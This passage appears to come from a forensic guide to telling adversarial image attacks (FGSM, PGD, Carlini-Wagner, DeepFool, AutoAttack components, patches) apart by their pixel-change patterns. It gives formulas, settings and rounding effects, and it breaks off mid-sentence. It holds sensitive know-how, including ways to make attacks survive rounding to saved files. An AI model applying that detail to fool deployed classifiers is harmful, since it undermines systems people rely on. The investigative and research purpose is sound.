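The longer PGD runs, the more its output resembles FGSM's. Moon and colleagues ran it to convergence on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels and found that most values in the perturbation were +8 or −8. Results on ImageNet were similar. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, which includes adaptive versions of PGD, made 70.43% of its changes at the full budget of +4 or −4 levels across 1,000 adversarial examples.

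Finding many pixel changes at the bound therefore doesn't prove that the attack was FGSM. The remaining values help distinguish it from PGD. If the exact clean image is available and the attacked file hasn't been altered, a change of +3 on a mid-grey pixel rules out plain FGSM with a budget of 8. Hundreds of such changes scattered over the image would be hard to attribute to a saving error.

PGD can also stop well short of the bound. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier with a budget of 4 levels and steps of 1 level, and half of the images needed no more than three steps. If the attacker starts from the unmodified image and stops after three steps, the pixel changes are −3, −1, +1 and +3. An investigator would see a largest change of 3 and might report a budget of 3, although the attacker had allowed 4. Three popular attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial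 Robustness Toolbox, complete every step even after the label has flipped, so their standard PGD usually leaves a fuller pattern of changes than the attack needed.

A poorly chosen step size can have the same effect as stopping early. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example? (2023)* found that some standard step sizes were too small for PGD to reach its budget, so the effective budget was much lower than the stated one.

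*Fast is better than free* (2020) trains models with a hybrid of the two attacks, FGSM with a random start. The attack shifts each pixel value randomly by up to 8 levels, takes one step of 10 levels, and clips the total change to 8. When the step is upward, the change lands between 2 and 18 before clipping. Clipping sets 10/16 of these changes, or 62.5%, to 8 and leaves the rest spread evenly between 2 and 8. Downward steps mirror this, so the histogram of changes has tall spikes at −8 and 8, a low shelf beside each spike, and a gap between −2 and 2. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that the random start makes the average size of the change smaller than the full budget, and here it is just under 7 levels.

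### The L2 version

Under L2 no single value has a limit of its own, so there is no reason to take the sign. The step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2}\right)$$

Here g_t is the gradient at the current image. If the perturbation is longer than ε, the projection shrinks all of its values by the same factor to bring its length back to ε. The one-step version, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the Fast Gradient L2 method, scales the gradient to length ε.

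If one value's gradient is ten times another's, a single step moves it ten times as far, as with the graded changes in the earlier four-pixel example. Most changes are small and a few are large, so the histogram has one peak at zero instead of a pile-up at each end. The attack doesn't limit each value's change separately, so the changes don't fall into even steps. The most useful measurement is the total length of the perturbation, which should be close to the budget if the attack took enough steps.

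Rounding can ruin that measurement. Nicholson and Emanuele used L2 budgets from 0.25 to 2. A budget of 0.25 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image changes each value by about 0.16 levels. Rounding to the nearest level erases changes smaller than half a level, so only the values with the largest changes leave a trace. A CIFAR-10 image has far fewer values, so the same budget changes each by about 1.15 levels and much more of it survives.

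The attacker has this problem too, because an attack that works in memory may fail once the image is saved. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes the mismatch between the real-valued image that an attack computes and the whole-number image that a deployed system accepts. If the file in evidence still fools the model, either enough of the perturbation survived the rounding or the attacker checked the saved version and repaired it.

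### Where the two attacks coincide

PGD is the same as FGSM when it starts from the original image and takes one step equal to the budget, as *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019) points out. A larger step gives the same result because the projection cuts it back to the budget. No test on the image can show which function the attacker called, but the distinction hardly matters.

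FGSM and PGD can also give the same result when PGD takes many steps. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient has the same sign everywhere, so every PGD step pushes each value in the same direction. Given enough steps to cross the box, PGD reaches the corner that FGSM reaches in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for this kind of model, so more steps can't improve on it. The results differ only in values with a zero gradient, which FGSM leaves unchanged and PGD leaves where the random start put them. Random-looking changes in a region that doesn't affect the model's output, with full-budget changes everywhere else, are therefore good evidence of a random start.

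Mądry and colleagues observed that at small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find adversarial examples close to those of PGD. Rounding makes the two attacks even harder to tell apart. With a budget of one level, each saved change can only be −1, 0 or +1, whichever attack produced it. PGD may leave more zeros, but a few zeros in a perturbation that is otherwise nonzero are weak evidence of PGD. The most precise finding available may then be "a signed-gradient attack with a budget of about one level".

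### What each attack is used for now

Researchers now use FGSM mainly as a quick check and as a fast way to generate examples for adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats it as a minimum test, since a model that fails against FGSM isn't robust in any meaningful sense. Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, so a one-step attack saves a lot of time. Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods on the same network in *FastAT Benchmark*, many of them variants of FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the best version of PGD training took 7,027 seconds and produced a model that classified 50.5% of images correctly under AutoAttack. An FGSM variant that reuses gradients from earlier in training took 2,647 seconds and reached 49.9%. Plain FGSM training reached 37.3%.

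One-step training can also fail. *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a model's accuracy against PGD drops to 0% within a few passes through the training data while its accuracy against FGSM rises sharply. If the target model was trained this way, FGSM may fail on it almost every time, so PGD is the more likely of the two in an incident.

PGD is used mainly for testing. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls accuracy under fixed-step PGD a standard benchmark, but one sensitive to the attack's settings. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a ten-step version as its default for comparing training and test images. Many researchers also use AutoAttack, which includes AutoPGD, a version of PGD with momentum and a changing step size (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). AutoPGD therefore doesn't necessarily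 leave the regular gaps of a fixed step.

An attacker with the target's weights has little reason to prefer FGSM, since PGD is stronger and takes seconds. Without the weights, the choice is less clear. Mądry and colleagues attacked a hardened CIFAR-10 model directly and found that its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 50.0% under seven-step PGD. When they computed the attacks on an ordinary copy of the network and transferred them, accuracy was 85.6% under FGSM and 86.0% under PGD, so the extra steps gained nothing. FGSM therefore remains a plausible candidate when the attacker probably worked from a different model.

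Attackers may well copy settings from published work, so these settings are sensible first guesses. They all have a budget of 8 levels. The patterns are what to expect in a lossless file at the resolution the attacker worked in, for pixels well away from black and white.

| Source | Step size in levels | Number of steps | Expected changes in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 1 | 10 | Even numbers, plus a few at −7 and +7 |
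| Mądry and colleagues | 2 | 7 in training, 20 in testing | Even numbers above a lower count of odd ones |
| *Fast is better than free* (testing) | 2 | 50, from ten random starts | Even numbers above a lower count of odd ones |
| Doldo and colleagues | 2 | Up to 1,000, from zero | Even numbers only |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | 0.08 | 250 | Any whole number from −8 to 8 |

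## Carlini-Wagner: a search for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD try to maximize the classifier's loss within a preset limit on perturbation size, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient attacks into these two types, which it calls fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks.

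### The L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner published a version for each of the three norms. In the L2 version, the attacker chooses a target label t and wants the shortest perturbation that makes the model output it. Gradient methods can't handle that condition directly, because the label changes abruptly, so the attack replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

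Here Z_i is the logit for class i, and the difference inside f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit. While this difference is positive, the model gives some other label. The confidence setting κ (kappa) is the lead the target's logit must reach before f stops falling. Beyond that lead, only the squared length matters, and minimizing it shrinks the perturbation. With κ = 0, the value in Carlini and Wagner's main experiments, the search ends where the two logits are almost equal.

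Earlier attacks had mostly used cross-entropy as the penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and found that cross-entropy did worst. Near a confidently classified image, the probabilities hardly respond to small changes, so c must be very large for the search to make progress. Near the decision boundary, where the label changes, the probabilities respond about 500,000 times as strongly, and the same c makes the search move quickly toward the target label without keeping the change small. The logits change almost linearly along the way, so one value of c can work throughout.

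Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Instead of clipping them, the attack writes each one as

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

and searches over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid image.

Carlini and Wagner choose c by searching for the smallest value that makes the attack succeed, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. On handwritten digits, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always did but produced larger perturbations.

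The four-pixel classifier, with weights of 4, −2, 1 and 0 and a starting score of +6, shows why. Here the score represents the gap between the correct class's logit and the target's. Until the score reaches zero, the best trade-off is to change each pixel by −c/2 times its weight. With c = 0.4, the score falls only to 1.8 and the attack fails. With c = 4/7, the changes are −1.14, +0.57, −0.29 and 0, which is the shortest L2 solution found earlier. A larger c gives the same answer here because f is flat past the boundary, but on a real network it can send the early steps in a poor direction.

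### What the attack leaves in the pixels

At the solution, the gradients of the squared length and the penalty cancel, so for pixels away from black and white, each change is proportional to that pixel value's influence on the logit gap, measured at the adversarial example. This influence varies widely across an image, so most changes are close to zero, a few are much larger, and they don't cluster at a shared maximum. Pixels that start out pure black or white tend to change little because tanh is almost flat there, whereas FGSM can still change them by the full budget.

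L2 PGD also leaves graded changes, but their length is usually close to a preset budget. In a Carlini-Wagner attack, the length depends on the image, the target label and the model. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had an average length of 0.17 for the easiest target class, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. Training the model on adversarial examples has an even larger effect. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports a median length of 0.21 for the attack on an ordinary ImageNet network and 1.17 on an adversarially trained one.

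An investigator with several images from the same attacker can compare the sizes of their perturbations. Unless the attacker changed the budget, FGSM perturbations will all have the same largest pixel change, and L2 PGD perturbations will have similar L2 lengths. The L2 lengths of Carlini-Wagner perturbations will vary from image to image.

The average length of 0.33 for a random target matches the figure from Yao and colleagues. An FGSM perturbation of 8/255 is about five times as long. The next table converts these and other lengths to the root mean square change per colour value (the square root of the average squared change), measured in levels. The FGSM length is calculated from its budget, and the median for a newer CIFAR-10 network comes from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. The other lengths are averages from Carlini and Wagner.

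| Attack and images | Values per image | L2 length | Root-mean-square change in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM at 8/255, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, handwritten digits, random target | 784 | 1.76 | 16 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10, random target | 3,072 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10, newer network, any wrong label | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ImageNet, random target | 268,203 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
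| Carlini-Wagner, ImageNet, any wrong label | 268,203 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

With κ = 0, the adversarial example sits just past the source model's decision boundary. The top two classes have nearly equal probabilities, and shrinking the perturbation slightly should restore the original label. The investigator can test this by measuring the margin.

A confident wrong answer doesn't rule the attack out, though, because an attacker who plans to transfer the image has good reason to raise κ. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data and found that the transfer rate rose steadily with κ, approaching 100% at κ = 20. At that setting, the source model assigns the target label nearly 500 million times the probability of the runner-up.

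Some attacks called Carlini-Wagner don't find the smallest change. Yao and colleagues fixed c at 0.1, 1 or 10, and *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) lists values of 100 and 1,000. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that values this high give larger perturbations than necessary. The original attack restarts from random points near the clean image, so two runs can produce different adversarial images.

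### The L0 and L-infinity versions

Gradient descent can't minimise the number of changed pixels, so the L0 version works by elimination. It runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least to the wrong label, and fixes that pixel at its original value. It repeats this on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. Most of the image is unchanged, with large changes at a few scattered points. For random targets, the attack changed an average of 13 of 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 410 of about 89,000 on ImageNet.

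An older L0 attack, JSMA, works in the opposite direction, adding one or two pixels at a time to the set it changes. It sets each one to 0 or 255, so changed pixels with intermediate values are evidence against the original JSMA.

For L-infinity, penalising only the largest change works badly, because the search lowers one value while another rises to replace it. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold. Whenever all the changes fit below it, they cut the threshold by 10% and search again, stopping when the changes no longer fit. Changes below the threshold are not penalised, so this version does leave a shared ceiling, but one that varies from image to image and need not be a round number. The ceiling averaged about 3.3 levels on CIFAR-10 for a random target and one level on ImageNet for any wrong label. At one level, the saved file can look like FGSM output.

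The name "CW L-infinity" can also refer to a different method. Souri and colleagues ran their version with preset budgets of 4, 8 and 16, so the limit on how much any pixel can change should be the same for every image attacked at a given budget.

### Why saving the image can undo the attack

Suppose one unit in the four-pixel example is one level. The shortest solution, (−1.14, +0.57, −0.29, 0), rounds to (−1, +1, 0, 0). The score is then 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, which is on the boundary but not across it, so the attack fails.

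On a large image, rounding weakens the attack more than random errors of the same size, which would mostly cancel out. Wherever rounding erases a change, its error is exactly opposite to the perturbation. For the ImageNet perturbation of length 0.32, at most a tenth of the values can have moved by half a level or more, so rounding resets at least 90% of them to their clean levels. With κ = 0, the attack has no margin to offset this loss.

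*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* measured the effect of rounding using the attacks' public code. On 100 ImageNet photographs, rounding cut the success of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack from 100% to 10%. The basic iterative method, which moves in whole levels, stayed at 100%. But rounding spoiled 90% of the examples made by the Foolbox library's version of that method, which by default finished by pulling each image back towards the clean one until it reached the boundary. Stopping at the boundary is enough to make an attack fragile, whichever algorithm it uses.

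Carlini and Wagner wrote that rounding would "slightly degrade" their examples. That is easier to understand for handwritten digits, where the typical change is 16 levels, than for photographs, where it is less than one. To repair the rounded examples, they used a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. They report that the search never failed, and their success rates include this step. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* tested the repaired version on digits and found that far more examples survived, with no increase in the size of the perturbation.

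In the four-pixel case, the smallest repair is to lower the third pixel by one level. The perturbation becomes (−1, +1, −1, 0), the same one FGSM produces with a budget of one level, and the score becomes −1. After rounding and repair, the two attacks can produce the same file.

Another remedy is to raise κ. With κ = 3, the unrounded changes are 1.5 times as large, at (−1.71, +0.86, −0.43, 0). They round to (−2, +1, 0, 0), which takes the score to −4. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* found that higher confidence also helped on real images, but made the perturbation larger. *DMS* uses the gradient to decide which way to round each value, so a small change isn't automatically rounded to zero.

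The unrepaired attack with κ = 0 is therefore a poor candidate when a large photograph saved as an 8-bit file still fools the model. A repaired version, a higher κ or a different attack would fit better.

### DeepFool

DeepFool heads for nearly the same point by a shorter route. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a linear classifier that has two classes and a score f. The shortest way to its boundary is a straight line at right angles to it:

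$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

For the four pixels this gives −6/21 times the weights, the same solution as the Carlini-Wagner attack but in a single step.

With a real network, DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current image. For each rival class, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the logit gap by the length of that gap's gradient. It moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recalculates everything, and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure the image has crossed the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that the search usually takes fewer than four rounds. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, DeepFool needed 14 gradient computations per image and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 90,000. The extra computation matters little to someone attacking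 a single image, since Carlini and Wagner needed at most a few minutes for each.

Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool both leave graded changes whose total length varies from image to image, and both stop close to the decision boundary. Rounding removes much of the fine detail that could separate them. It also cut DeepFool's success rate from 100% to 23% in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. Souri and colleagues found that DeepFool was the hardest attack to recognise on one of their two image collections, even from the true perturbation.

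The differences are easier to see with the source model. A minimal perturbation meets the boundary at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient there is 1. DeepFool adds up a few steps computed at different points, and the total can point well away from the gradient. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.89 on a small, simple network but only 0.14 on ResNet-18, a deeper one. DeepFool also tends to go too far. On ResNet-18, the researchers could typically shrink its perturbations by about 10% before the original label returned. On another CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations had a median length of 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

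An investigator who has only the file can't identify the attack from the perturbation's length alone, because they don't know how short it could have been. The wrong label can also help, because the original DeepFool can't target a chosen class. A series of images that all receive the same unlikely label therefore suggests a different attack.

DeepFool also has an L-infinity version that moves every value by the same amount, in the direction of the gradient's sign. On the four-pixel classifier, that amount is 6/7. The result looks like FGSM with an unusual budget that changes from image to image.

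### From defensive distillation to newer attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attack became known in 2016 for breaking defensive distillation, a defence proposed by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. The defender divides the network's logits by a large number, such as 100, during training and removes the division once the network is in use. The logits grow during training to compensate, so the finished network gives probabilities that a computer often rounds to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy then vanishes, leaving attacks that rely on it with no direction to follow. In early tests, the defence cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%.

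Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first got around this by scaling the logits back down in an existing attack, which then succeeded on 96.4% of digit images. Their new attacks used the logits directly and succeeded on every image they tried, in all three norms. The defence did force the attacker to make larger changes, raising their average L2 length on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60.

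Two years later, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, still called Carlini-Wagner the most effective white-box L2 attack. Their method, DDN, adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation separately and achieved comparable results in as few as 100 steps.

DDN has since overtaken the Carlini-Wagner attack. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and ranked DDN first in L2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while Carlini-Wagner missed the top five. They allowed each attack only 2,000 passes through the model, which put Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage because it normally takes 10,000 steps for every value of c. But Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' improved DeepFool still found shorter perturbations when they ran Carlini-Wagner for tens of thousands of steps, with a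 median of 0.09 against 0.21 on an ordinary ImageNet network. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks because each one gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work.

A short, graded perturbation that ends at the boundary could therefore come from any of these newer methods. It could also come from a fixed-budget attack combined with a search for the smallest budget that works. Cinà and colleagues ran AutoPGD this way, and it ranked among the top five in L2. Without further evidence, "a minimum-norm L2 attack" is a safer finding than "Carlini-Wagner".

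## AutoAttack: four attacks run in sequence

PGD needs a step size and a number of steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needs a good value of c. A researcher who chooses these settings badly may see an attack fail and conclude that a defence works. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove those choices. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the user supplies only the model, the images, the norm and the budget.

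Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy, the percentage of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. They tested 49 models from papers on defences, and for 48 of them AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for 8 of those. One model that classifies digits fell from a reported 64% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was within 0.03 points of the reported one, which came from a test that restarted PGD 180 times and took much more computation.

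The standard version runs AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, then AutoPGD aimed at particular wrong classes, then FAB, and finally Square Attack.

### AutoPGD

AutoPGD adds momentum to PGD and adjusts the step size as it goes. Under L-infinity, its update is

$$u_t = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \eta_t\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big), \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + 0.75\,(u_t-\delta_t) + 0.25\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t-1})\big)$$

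Here η is the step size, g is the gradient at the current image, and Π clips the result to the budget. Plain PGD would move to u, while AutoPGD moves three-quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. The first step has no previous move to add, so it goes all the way to u.

The step size starts at twice the budget. In a run of 100 steps, the software checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

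- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The last check left the step size alone, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After AutoPGD halves the step size, it resumes the search from the point with the highest loss so far. It therefore explores the permitted region with long steps before refining the best result with shorter ones. With cross-entropy loss, AutoPGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models.

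These rules affect the finished image. With a budget of 8 levels, the first step is 16 levels, the full width of the permitted range, so it moves all values with a nonzero gradient to −8 or +8 and erases their random starts. A value at +8 then moves only when its gradient changes sign, and where it lands depends on the step size at that moment.

| Step size in levels | First position after leaving +8 |
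|---|---|
| 16 | −4 |
| 8 | +2 |
| 4 | +5 |
| 2 | +6.5 |
| 1 | +7.25 |

Later steps include momentum and produce many other values. The histogram should therefore have tall spikes at −8 and +8 with an irregular scatter between them, without the even gaps that plain PGD can leave. *GreedyPixel* reports that about 70% of AutoAttack's changes are at the full budget, which fits this pattern.

Torchattacks' version of AutoPGD completes every step and keeps the latest image that fools the model. That image has usually had time to move well past the decision boundary, so the model may give the wrong label with high confidence. This version runs 10 steps by default, compared with AutoAttack's 100, and checks the step size at every step from the second onwards.

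### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The cross-entropy gradient can vanish when a model is extremely confident, as it did with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 model with very large logits, where almost every entry in the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, made PGD work much better.

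For the second attack in the sequence, they replaced cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. For correct class y and target class t, the targeted version is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 10, 7, 4 and 2, the first belongs to the correct class and the attacker targets the second. The loss is −3/7. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −3/7, as does adding a constant to each of them. The attack raises the loss, which becomes positive once the target's logit overtakes the correct one.

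Targeted AutoPGD cut the accuracy of the model with very large logits to 41%, whereas cross-entropy AutoPGD had left it at 80%. It was also the most reliable of the four attacks. Run alone, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for cross-entropy AutoPGD and 17 for Square Attack.

AutoAttack runs this attack separately for the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 those are all the wrong classes, but on ImageNet they are nine out of 999. An investigator who has the source model and the clean image can check whether the final label is among the nine. A match is weak evidence of this attack, since other untargeted attacks also tend to end in a class that had a high logit on the clean image. The formula needs at least four classes, so this attack can't run on a classifier that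 only sorts images into real and fake.

Both AutoPGD attacks use the same update rule and differ only in the loss, so their pixel changes should follow the same pattern. An investigator who has only the image has little chance of telling which loss the attacker used.

### FAB

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, had already published FAB, a minimum-norm attack that resembles DeepFool but keeps pulling the search back towards the clean image. It works in four steps:

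1. Estimate the boundary by treating the model as linear around the current image.
2. Find the nearest point on that boundary to the current image, and the nearest point to the clean image.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, stepping slightly beyond it to help cross the real boundary.
4. If the label has changed, record the image if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back towards the clean image. Either way, return to step 1.

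After the last round, FAB searches along the line between the clean image and the closest adversarial example it found for a point nearer the boundary.

FAB stops at the decision boundary, so the size of its perturbation varies from image to image, as with the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the correct one. Rounding pixel values made most adversarial examples from other attacks of this kind fail, so few FAB images are likely to still fool the classifier after being saved as ordinary files. Croce and Hein left FAB out when they tested models with random components, because a small variation in the classifier would probably restore the correct label.

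### Square Attack

Square Attack submits an image, reads the scores and keeps a random change if it helps. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the L-infinity version:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift red, green and blue up or down by the full budget, choosing each direction at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose a random direction for each colour. Set every change inside the square to the full budget in those directions.
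3. Keep the square if it reduces the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. Otherwise, restore what was there.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because they found convolutional networks, the usual type for images, particularly sensitive to them. In AutoAttack, a square initially covers 80% of the image's area, and the attack can make up to 5,000 queries. On a 32-pixel-wide image, the squares start 29 pixels wide and shrink to 20 pixels after 10 queries, 14 after 50 and 10 after 200.

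Square Attack changes every pixel value by exactly plus or minus the budget, except where a value is too close to black or white to change by the full amount. A histogram of the changes therefore looks like FGSM's, and an investigator who checks only the histogram could confuse the two. But the perturbation, viewed as an image, consists of flat, overlapping blocks in at most eight colours. The attack starts with vertical stripes, which remain wherever no accepted square has covered them and make up the whole perturbation if they fool the model on their own.

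The blocks should also survive resizing better than FGSM's changes. Inside a flat block, neighbouring pixels all move in the same direction, so averaging them leaves the change at full strength.

The L2 version starts with a five-by-five grid of tiles, each containing two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges. Each later update removes the perturbation from one square window and uses the freed budget to strengthen another. The final perturbation has strong spots and blank areas, and its L2 norm is close to the budget.

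### Which images reach which attack

AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of its four attacks does. For their published tables, Croce and Hein ran every attack on every image, but the public code first sets aside the images that the model already gets wrong. It then runs each attack only on the images on which all earlier attacks failed, and stops early if none are left. *Less is More?*, a 2025 study of AutoAttack's components by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, describes the same sequence.

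*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a sample run with just two attacks in sequence. Before the attacks, the model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. Cross-entropy AutoPGD fooled it on 19 of those, and the next attack, run only on the remaining 27, fooled it on one more.

The code also returns an image unchanged if the model already misclassified it or if all four attacks failed on it. An investigator who has the complete output of a run should therefore expect to find unaltered images in it.

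An undefended model has little resistance to cross-entropy AutoPGD at common budgets, so almost no images should be left for the later attacks. Almost all adversarial examples made on such a model should then come from cross-entropy AutoPGD. This is an inference from the code, since none of these studies counted the traces in such a set. The published results support only a narrower version of the claim that a mixture of traces points to a hardened source model.

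The next table estimates the percentage of successful adversarial examples that each attack would produce in a sequential run on five CIFAR-10 models. The estimates are based on Croce and Hein's accuracy figures for the separate attacks. One of the models uses k-winners-take-all, a design that makes the model's output jump abruptly as the pixels change, so gradients are a poor guide.

| Model | Cross-entropy AutoPGD | Targeted AutoPGD, at least | FAB and Square Attack together, at most |
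|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, a later variant | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| k-winners-take-all | 65% | 13% | 23% |
| Model with very large logits | 4% | 94% | 2% |

Cross-entropy AutoPGD accounts for more than 90% of the successes even on the two models with conventional adversarial training, so a uniform set of AutoPGD images is not evidence that the source model was undefended. The model with very large logits would also produce a uniform-looking set, because the two AutoPGD attacks produce such similar images.

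A set that contains mostly AutoPGD images and a noticeable minority of Square Attack images, recognisable by their flat blocks, suggests a source model with misleading gradients. Melis and colleagues ran the sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three adversarially trained models, FAB and Square Attack together raised the success rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. On a fourth model, whose defence relied on making gradients useless, Square Attack alone added about 10 points and FAB added nothing. However, an attacker who ran AutoPGD and Square Attack separately could produce the same mixture.

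FAB images should be rare in any such set, and hard to recognise. FAB runs only on images for which both AutoPGD attacks have failed with the full budget. If they failed because the model actually resists changes of that size, the smallest change that works is probably only just within the budget. A largest change of 7.6 levels would round to 8 in the saved file, so the size of the change would no longer distinguish the image.

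For each image, AutoAttack stops at the first attack that works, so the file contains traces of only that attack. An investigator could conclude at most that the image came from AutoPGD or Square Attack, and the attacker could have run either on its own. Traces of AutoAttack's full sequence can show up only across a set of images, if at all.

### How researchers use AutoAttack now

AutoAttack is still the usual test for defences against small perturbations. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard built around it, the top CIFAR-10 model has 73.71% robust accuracy and an ordinary undefended model has 0%, both with a budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls AutoAttack widely accepted. The 98 CIFAR-10 models *VanillaBench* took from RobustBench date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the newest defences.

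Researchers often run only part of the sequence. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it posed no threat to the models under test, and cuts the steps from 100 to 40. Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two AutoPGD attacks unless the tester suspects misleading gradients, because the full sequence needed about 30 times as many passes through the model as cross-entropy AutoPGD alone. HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack*, a guide to a model-testing library, uses the name for a list of attacks the user selects. A mention of "AutoAttack" in an attacker's notes or scripts therefore doesn't show which attacks ran.

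The standard version also overestimates some defences. RobustBench records lower figures when other tests have found them:

| Defence | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known figure | How testers lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | AutoPGD with a substitute gradient for the part of the model that blocks gradients |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Adding AutoPGD examples transferred from the network on which the defence was built |
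| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Cross-entropy AutoPGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

Croce and colleagues try to avoid such cases by accepting only defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the model. They also invite adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for a particular defence.

*Auto-ART* (2026) calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving" and proposes an automated testing tool. It also describes RDI, a robustness measure based on how well a model separates classes internally, which runs about 30 times as fast as PGD. RDI could replace some uses of AutoAttack in research, but attackers have no use for it because it doesn't create adversarial examples. Adaptive attacks matter more in an investigation. As the MeanSparse test shows, they can keep AutoPGD's update rule and change only the gradient calculation, so the pixel changes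 may look like those of the standard attack.

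## Adversarial patches: an unrestricted change to one region

An adversarial patch can change the pixels in one region of an image by any amount. It is usually easy to see, unlike most of the perturbations described so far, but an attacker can print it and place it in front of a camera without needing access to the image file.

### One pattern for many scenes

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a single sticker that would make a classifier give a chosen label to any photograph. Let p be the patch, x a photograph, l a location in it and t a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size. The operator A transforms the patch and pastes it into the photograph, overwriting what was there. The attacker then looks for

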